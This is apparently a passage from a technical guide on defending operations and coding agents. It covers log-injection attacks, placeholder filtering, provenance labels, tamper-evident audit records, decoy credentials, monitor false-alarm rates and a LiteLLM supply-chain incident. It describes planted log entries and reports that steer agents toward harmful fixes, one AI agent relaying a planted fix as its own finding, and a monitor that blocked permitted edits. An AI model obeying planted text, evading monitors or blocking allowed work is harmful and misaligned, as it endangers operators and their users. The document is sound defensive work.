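Telemetry is easier to clean than a pull request description because much of it has a known structure. The server writes the time and status code, so an outsider can't insert text into either. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating the fields the server writes from those the client supplies. Software that links related events should use only the server's fields. Client text should be limited in length and clearly marked before it reaches the model. The two authors acknowledge that their prototype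 doesn't yet do most of this.

Pasquini and colleagues go further and remove the text. Their filter, AIOpsShield, would turn a failed login at the shop into something like this:

| Field | Who decides its content | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The server | `14:17:29` |
| Status code | The server | `401` |
| Software version | The shop's developers | `5.2.1` |
| Username tried | The visitor | `username-12` |
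| User agent | The visitor | `browser-42` |

The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can tell that 400 failed logins used the same username, even though it can't read the name.

The defender finds the fields that need placeholders by sending a unique marker through every application input the software can find, then searching the telemetry for it. An outsider could put text wherever the marker appears. A language model writes a pattern for each kind of entry, and the filter uses these patterns while the system runs. The setup uses no text from real visitors, so an attacker can't influence the model that writes the patterns. The researchers still advise checking the patterns by hand.

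AIOpsShield stopped every attack when the researchers repeated their main experiment. But the attackers didn't adapt to it, and it filters only the fields found during setup. A new release can add log messages, so the team would have to repeat the setup regularly. Some messages also have no structure that a pattern can capture. A stricter filter could hide every entry it doesn't recognise, but new faults often produce new kinds of entries, so the agent might lose the ones it needs most.

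To check whether placeholders made agents worse at diagnosis, the researchers also ran an agent three times on each of 12 tasks without any attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs with the original telemetry and 17 of 36 with the filter. This is encouraging, but a test of this size could easily miss a drop of ten percentage points, and the agent failed five of the tasks every time with or without the filter. The tasks also involved faults such as a wrong network port or a missing database user, where customers' text hardly matters for diagnosis.

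### Labelling sources and confirming a diagnosis

Sometimes the agent does need text written by a stranger, for example to find out which input crashed the checkout code. The harness should then label where the text came from. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend attaching this label outside the text when a tool returns its result. If the harness instead looks for a statement of origin inside the text, an attacker can write a false one. The paper cites an experiment in which one planted line defeated such a check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

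The label must also stay attached to the text when another AI system processes it. In Tenet's Sentry attack, Sentry's own agent, Seer, read the false report and presented the planted fix as its own finding. The coding agent accepted Seer's analysis and ran the command. Under information-flow control, Seer's analysis would have kept the label of the stranger's report, and a policy could have stopped the coding agent from acting on it.

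Before anyone acts on a diagnosis, the system should confirm it with a source that outsiders can't write to. Suppose the diagnosis from the log is that pages are failing because the web server is too old for the site's encryption settings. The system can check the deployment history for recent changes to the server or those settings, and send a test request from inside the company to see whether encryption works. If both checks look normal and all the failed requests were for pages that never existed, the diagnosis is probably wrong.

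Metrics are harder to fake with text, but outsiders can still influence them. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, the attacker caused enough errors to trigger an alert. A high error count confirms that requests are failing but doesn't identify the cause.

Pandey and Bhujang suggest a similar rule for security analysis. If the model concludes that an event is harmless, it should cite the exact fields that support this conclusion. It should recommend doing nothing only if ordinary software can check that evidence. For severe alerts, a person should decide.

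### Restricting automatic fixes to an approved list

An agent can diagnose most faults with read-only access. If the team also wants it to make repairs, the agent can choose from a short list of fixes that engineers have prepared instead of writing its own commands. None of the harmful fixes in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment would belong on such a list. The tool that applies the fixes should also limit the options within each one. Otherwise, an agent allowed to "install a version" could still pick the vulnerable version an attacker suggested.

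A list for the online shop might look like this:

| Fix | Limit built into the tool | How an outsider could still misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | One copy at a time, at most three times an hour | Cause errors so that the agent keeps restarting it |
| Return to the previous release | Only the last approved release, and never if that would undo a security fix | Make a good release look faulty |
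| Turn off a new feature | Only features that the shop can run without | Get a useful feature removed |
| Add servers | Up to a fixed number | Increase the shop's costs |

A planted log entry can still cause an unnecessary restart, but it can't make the agent install an attacker's software. The drawback is that the agent can't repair an unfamiliar fault, so an engineer may have to get up at night to fix a problem that the agent has diagnosed correctly.

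*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ladder of autonomy. At the bottom, an agent only finds and summarises information. Further up, it drafts changes, and at the top it applies them and checks the results. Each step should have a defined set of tools the agent may use and checks it can't bypass.

If a service slows down after a release, an agent might propose turning off a new feature. Software outside the agent then checks the proposal against company policy, applies the change in stages and reverses it if errors increase.

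The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that search for information and diagnose faults with tools. The evidence is much less complete for agents that change settings or run without supervision. A team should therefore start with diagnosis, compare the agent's proposals with what its engineers did, and then let the agent make fixes, adding one at a time.

### Keeping secrets and personal data out of the agent's logs

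Replacing outsiders' text with placeholders can still leave sensitive data in the logs. For example, an application may log its own database password in an error message. A filter for outsiders' text would miss the password because no outsider wrote it, so the team needs a separate rule about what the agent may see.

That rule is best applied in the application itself, before it writes the entry. If a later program removes a password, the original may already be in a local file, a backup or another company's monitoring service. Developers can make the logging code accept only fields they have approved, such as the order number and error type. This is safer than logging a whole request and removing known secrets, because a new field stays out of the log until someone approves it. Error reports need the same treatment because they can include request contents and variable values.

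An investigator often needs to know that two entries concern the same customer, but not who the customer is. Tokenization allows this by replacing the customer's identifier with the same stand-in each time. An ordinary hash of the identifier offers little protection if there are few possible values, because someone can hash each one and look for a match. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so someone who can test a billion a second could try them all in about 4.3 seconds.

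A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can test guesses against the result. Shah and Kathrotia recommend using keyed hashes for fixed identifiers in agents' audit records and keeping any full text that reviewers need in an encrypted or access-controlled store. The same approach suits production logs, provided the agent can't read the key or ask a service to hash its guesses. Changing the key limits the damage from a leak but breaks the link between a customer's old and new entries.

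Query limits reduce how much remaining sensitive data the agent can collect. A service that writes 1,000 log lines a minute produces 1.44 million a day. A tool that returns at most 200 lines, from one service and a 30-minute period, exposes far less. The limit has to cover the whole investigation, or the agent could repeat the query. Limits also help because, according to Manivannan and Alharthi, an agent with unrestricted access tends to fill its context with harmless events. Narrow limits make slow faults, such as a program that uses slightly more memory each day, harder to find. To help find these faults, the tool can return daily totals instead of individual log lines.

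Log entries sent to a model provider may remain in its transcripts after the company has deleted its own copies. Before connecting the agent, the company should check how long the provider stores prompts, who can read them and whether it uses them for training. It should check each product feature separately, because a feature that saves conversations or files may have different retention rules from a single model call. The company should also set a deletion date for the transcripts that the harness keeps.

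### What redaction hides from the investigator

Every method of redaction removes information that might explain a fault. Suppose the shop's checkout fails when a customer enters a price as `12,50` instead of `12.50`. The choice of redaction determines whether the agent can find the cause:

| What the log keeps | What the agent can find out | What it can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Checkout failed | Whether the input mattered |
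| A general label, such as `[price]` | The fault involves a price | Whether the failures share a value |
| A consistent token, such as `price-31` | The same value fails every time | What is unusual about it |
| A description of the format, such as "two digits, comma, two digits" | The comma may be the cause | The actual price |

The format description is the most useful here and contains no sentence from the customer. It isn't always safe, because an unusual format can identify a person and a detailed description of a short password makes it easier to guess. Passwords and keys should not be described at all.

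Some faults depend on the exact value, such as a surname with a rare character. In these cases, an engineer can request the original entry from a restricted store, which records who opened it and why. The engineer can then reproduce the fault with an invented surname containing the same character and give that test to the agent. This takes longer than giving the agent the original entry, but it keeps the customer's details and any planted text out of the agent's context.

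## Recording agent actions and revoking access

Teams need to record an agent's runs, much as the log store records who opens a restricted entry and why. If something goes wrong, they have to work out what the agent did, whose text influenced it and which credentials it could have exposed, and then revoke those credentials.

### What a record of a run contains

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to repair a failing build, and the agent opens a pull request. A useful record would contain:

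| Item | Example | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The maintainer's account and the event that started the run | Whether this person could authorise the work |
| Which identity acted | The build-repair agent, with the run's number | Which credentials to revoke |
| Model and harness versions | Exact version identifiers | Which other runs may have the same fault |
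| Sources read | The build log and three code files, with their authors | Where a false instruction came from |
| Tool calls | Each tool, its arguments and the time | What the agent tried to do |
| Policy decisions | The rule or approval that allowed each call | Whether a control failed or was missing |
| Resulting changes | The branch and commit identifier | What to check or undo |

An agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can carry out the same approved action several times. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend recording, outside the prompt, how many times the agent has used each approval.

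### Keeping the record out of the agent's control

The harness should log the agent's actions, because the model's own account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. The agent should have no permission to change the log, or an attacker who takes over the agent could erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agents can't tamper with. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), common tracing tools are instead designed to help developers debug agents, and they rely on the operator being cooperative.

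A hash chain makes tampering visible. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, which runs on a different machine from the agent, each row's hash depends on the row before it:

hash(*n*) = SHA-256(hash(*n* − 1), *n*, contents of row *n*)

If someone edits row 40, its hash no longer matches its contents. Recalculating that hash breaks the link to row 41. A person with full control of the database could recalculate the whole chain, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. The chain still can't reveal an action that the harness never recorded.

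A complete record of an agent's actions is worth stealing because it may hold prompts, personal data and tokens. In March 2026, LiteLLM, which makes an open-source gateway for calling many companies' models, reported that the gateway had leaked API keys into its logs. Some custom safety filters returned the whole request, and the gateway logged it with the keys in its headers. The keys could then spread to spending logs and traces.

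The record of an agent's actions can store a hash of each text and a pointer to the full version in a restricted store. For a credential, the record needs only the identifier that the issuer uses to revoke it, never the secret value. *aiAuthZ* describes how to erase old texts without breaking the hash chain. Each row's hash covers a digest of the text, so the operator can delete the text and keep the row.

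### What to record when information moves

A list of tool calls omits much of what happens in a long run. The harness also summarises earlier steps, saves notes for later sessions and passes work to other agents. Shah and Kathrotia identify eight such transfers and propose a record for each:

| Transfer | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file or tool result | The text contains a stranger's instructions | Source, trust label, hash and the call that returned it |
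| Building the prompt | The harness loads an unapproved instruction file or an unsuitable memory | Hashes of instruction files, tool descriptions and memories |
| Summarising earlier steps | The summary omits a limit that the user set | The limits before and after |
| Saving to memory | A false statement reaches later sessions | The sources and writer of the entry |
| Merging memories | A stranger's claim loses its label and looks authoritative | The original entries and their labels |
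| Acting | The agent goes beyond its approval | Tool, arguments, approval and time |
| Undoing steps | The files return to an earlier state, but memory or a cache does not | The version of each that the harness restored |
| Delegating | The second agent gets too much authority | The task, sources and permissions passed on |

Summaries are a serious weak point. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. In another, merging memories made claims look more authoritative than their sources justified in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system.

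The two researchers tested their own records on 120 normal runs and 120 runs with planted faults. The full records detected 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms, while a standard trace format detected 23.3% and flagged 35.0% of the normal runs. The full records also identified the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 48.3% without the links between each text and its sources.

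The records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with 1,000 transfers needs about half a megabyte, plus storage for the full texts. Most took well under a tenth of a millisecond to write. These results call for caution mainly because the researchers planted faults of the kinds their records were designed to show. An agent could still act through a channel the harness doesn't log, or an attacker could flood the log with events.

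### Unusual destinations, decoys and unused permissions

Each record of an outgoing request or message should include its destination, so that software can flag destinations the agent has never used before. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that looked for agents that read their memory and then sent a message, without considering the destination. In several settings, it flagged more than half of the harmless runs, because they contained the same operations as the harmful ones and differed only in the recipient's address. But destination alerts won't catch data that leaves through an approved service, for example in a public comment on GitHub.

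A decoy credential looks real but grants no access and has no legitimate use. If anyone tries to use it, the issuer alerts the team. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that this works even if nobody noticed the theft. The paper treats any contact with a decoy as a clear violation, but that is too strict for coding agents. An agent searching a folder may open the decoy by accident, so an alert on use is more reliable than an alert on reading.

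*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance of catching a thief who picks one credential at random as *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*), where *m* is the number of real credentials, *k* is the number of decoys and *β* is the probability that the alert fails. If the alert always works, one decoy among four real credentials gives a 20% chance, and four decoys raise it to 50%. Malware that tries every credential it finds would trigger any working decoy. A skilled thief may do better than chance, because decoys made from a template often lack the names and settings that the company's real credentials would have.

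The record also shows which permissions an agent has never used. The team can remove most of them and set an alert for the first time the agent uses one of the rest. Some alerts will be false, for example when a yearly task needs a permission that no other task uses. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists legitimate changes in behaviour and incomplete rules among the causes of false alarms.

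### How often monitors raise false alarms

Several studies measured false alarms over whole runs. *Tether* (2026) compared Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model, with a monitor that checks system calls against written rules. *AgentSpy* (2026) tested a monitor on Codex runs in which a skill file contained a harmful script. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test that applied general rules to old recordings of agents.

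| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Tether* | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| Auto mode, default settings | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| Auto mode, policy-aware version | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| *AgentSpy* | 14 of 18 | 0 of 32 |
| General rules on old recordings | 70.1% and 71.8% in two sets | 29.3% |

Only the first three rows come from the same test, which excluded runs that *Tether* was not designed to judge. Most of auto mode's false alarms came from blocking file edits that the task explicitly allowed. Anthropic reported a much lower false-alarm rate for auto mode, 0.4%, but measured it per action. At that rate, a run of 100 actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent.

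*AgentSpy*'s four misses were all backdoors. It raised no false alarms in 32 harmless runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10.7%, by the Wilson interval. The general rules did badly partly because the old recordings lacked approvals and times, so the software couldn't tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

At 1,000 harmless runs a day, a 2.3% false-alarm rate means 23 false alarms and a 35.3% rate means 353, more than most teams could investigate. These rates come from benchmarks, so a team should measure the rate on its own runs before it lets a monitor stop work automatically.

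### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

In October 2026, an attacker used LiteLLM's release pipeline to publish malware. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a key that the company exposed in May and failed to revoke. The key gave access to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for agents that write pull requests. The exact times below come mostly from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

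| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A LiteLLM commit exposes the platform's master key in a public repository. The company removes the commit and lists the key for revocation, but never revokes it. |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter the platform and takes the GitHub token its agents use. |
| 10 October, 22:11 | Workflows on throwaway branches send two maintainers' tokens to an outside address. The attacker deletes the run records minutes later. |
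| Week of 21 October | LiteLLM temporarily relaxes its release rules, so that any two engineers can start and approve a release. |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and points the release pipeline to a lookalike repository. |
| 11:39–11:46 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI and the container registries. |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes more run records. |
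| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack. |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package. |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the affected Docker images. |

LiteLLM had 136 days to revoke the key before the attacker used it. The agents' GitHub token made the mistake much worse because it belonged to the organisation's owner and carried the owner's full access. With a limited token, the attacker could have reached the platform without gaining control of every repository.

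The release rules offered little protection once the attacker had the owner's token. Wang reports that the attacker failed to get the pipeline change approved, then used the token to switch off the restrictions. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office. Restoring that rule would have made the attack easier to notice, but the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it too.

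Switching off the restrictions left a trace between 31 and 91 minutes before publication. An immediate alert to someone whose account wasn't compromised might have stopped the release. The deleted run records also show why a team should keep a copy of its logs where even an organisation owner can't remove them.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. One organisation can download a package many times, so this figure does not measure the number of victims. The attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

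### Revoking access in order

A team that suspects a stolen credential should work through these steps:

1. Stop the runs. The team cancels current jobs, disables the events that start new ones and saves the records before deleting any machines. LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every member but one from its GitHub organisation.
2. Invalidate the credential at its issuer. Removing it from a file or from the repository's history leaves it working, as LiteLLM's master key did. The team should then make a harmless request with the old credential and confirm that the service refuses it.
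3. Find the tokens that someone obtained with it. These include login sessions, refresh tokens and tokens from an exchange. Cancelling the first credential may not cancel them, so each needs its own check. The attacker may also have created new accounts or keys.
4. Replace everything the agent could have read, even if the logs don't show that it did. LiteLLM decided to revoke every token for its internal systems and suppliers. The new secrets should go only to clean machines, or the attacker may steal those as well.
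5. Clear caches and saved memory. The team deletes build caches that the run could write to, and memories that came from the hostile text.
6. Check what the pipeline has published since the first possible misuse. A valid signature isn't enough, because LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious release. The team should compare each package with the approved source and replace the signing key if the attacker could have used it.
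7. Notify users. The notice should name the affected versions and dates and explain what to do.

Some saved state is easy to miss in step 5. An inference server, which runs the model, may cache its calculations on earlier text to save time. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, cached calculations from cancelled steps changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the cancelled text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The problem occurs only if the server keeps a session's state after the harness cancels those steps.

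The last two steps shouldn't wait for the others. Once a team knows a release is malicious, any delay gives the attacker more time to use what the malware stole. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed version 1.107.0 on an internet-connected computer to change every password and key the computer could reach. Removing the package wouldn't cancel credentials the malware had already sent out.

Fast revocation also depends on who is available. LiteLLM took almost an hour longer to remove the Docker images than PyPI took to quarantine the package, because it had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. At least two people who are rarely asleep at the same time should be able to lock each registry. Broad revocation also stops legitimate work, which tempts teams to replace only the one key they know was affected. After an earlier attack in March, LiteLLM replaced adjacent keys as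 well as those it knew were affected, according to its *security townhall updates*.

### Retesting after a change

A control that worked last month may fail after an update. A new model may follow an instruction that the old one ignored, a new harness may add a tool that runs outside the sandbox, and a workflow edit may give a job another secret. Shah and Kathrotia argue that test results describe a particular pair of model and harness, not the model alone. LiteLLM, for example, weakened a control within days of an attack when it changed its workflow to relax a release rule.

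A team can retest in a disposable repository on the real platform:

1. Copy the workflow and its settings, but none of the real secrets.
2. Put a different fake secret in each place where a real one would be. The fake secrets grant no access, and if one leaks, its value shows where it came from.
3. Use an account with no special access to submit harmless test instructions. These ask the agent to reveal a fake secret or change a protected file.
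4. Look for the fake secrets in comments, commits, job logs and the log of a test server that the team controls.
5. Run some ordinary tasks, to check that the controls haven't made the agent useless.
6. Revoke a test credential during a run and time how long the service continues to accept it.

Step 4 needs evidence beyond the agent's own report of what it did. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) counts a theft only if the test server's log shows the expected request, and separately records whether the agent warned about the attack. This distinguishes an agent that recognised the attack from one that merely failed to carry it out. If the network filter blocks the request, the test shows that the filter works but not that the model would have refused.

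The team should repeat each test several times, because a model can behave differently on each run. A short set of tests can run automatically whenever someone changes the model, harness or workflow, and the full set can run before the new version gets access to real secrets. The project should use a fixed model version if the provider offers one, because otherwise the model may change without triggering any test.
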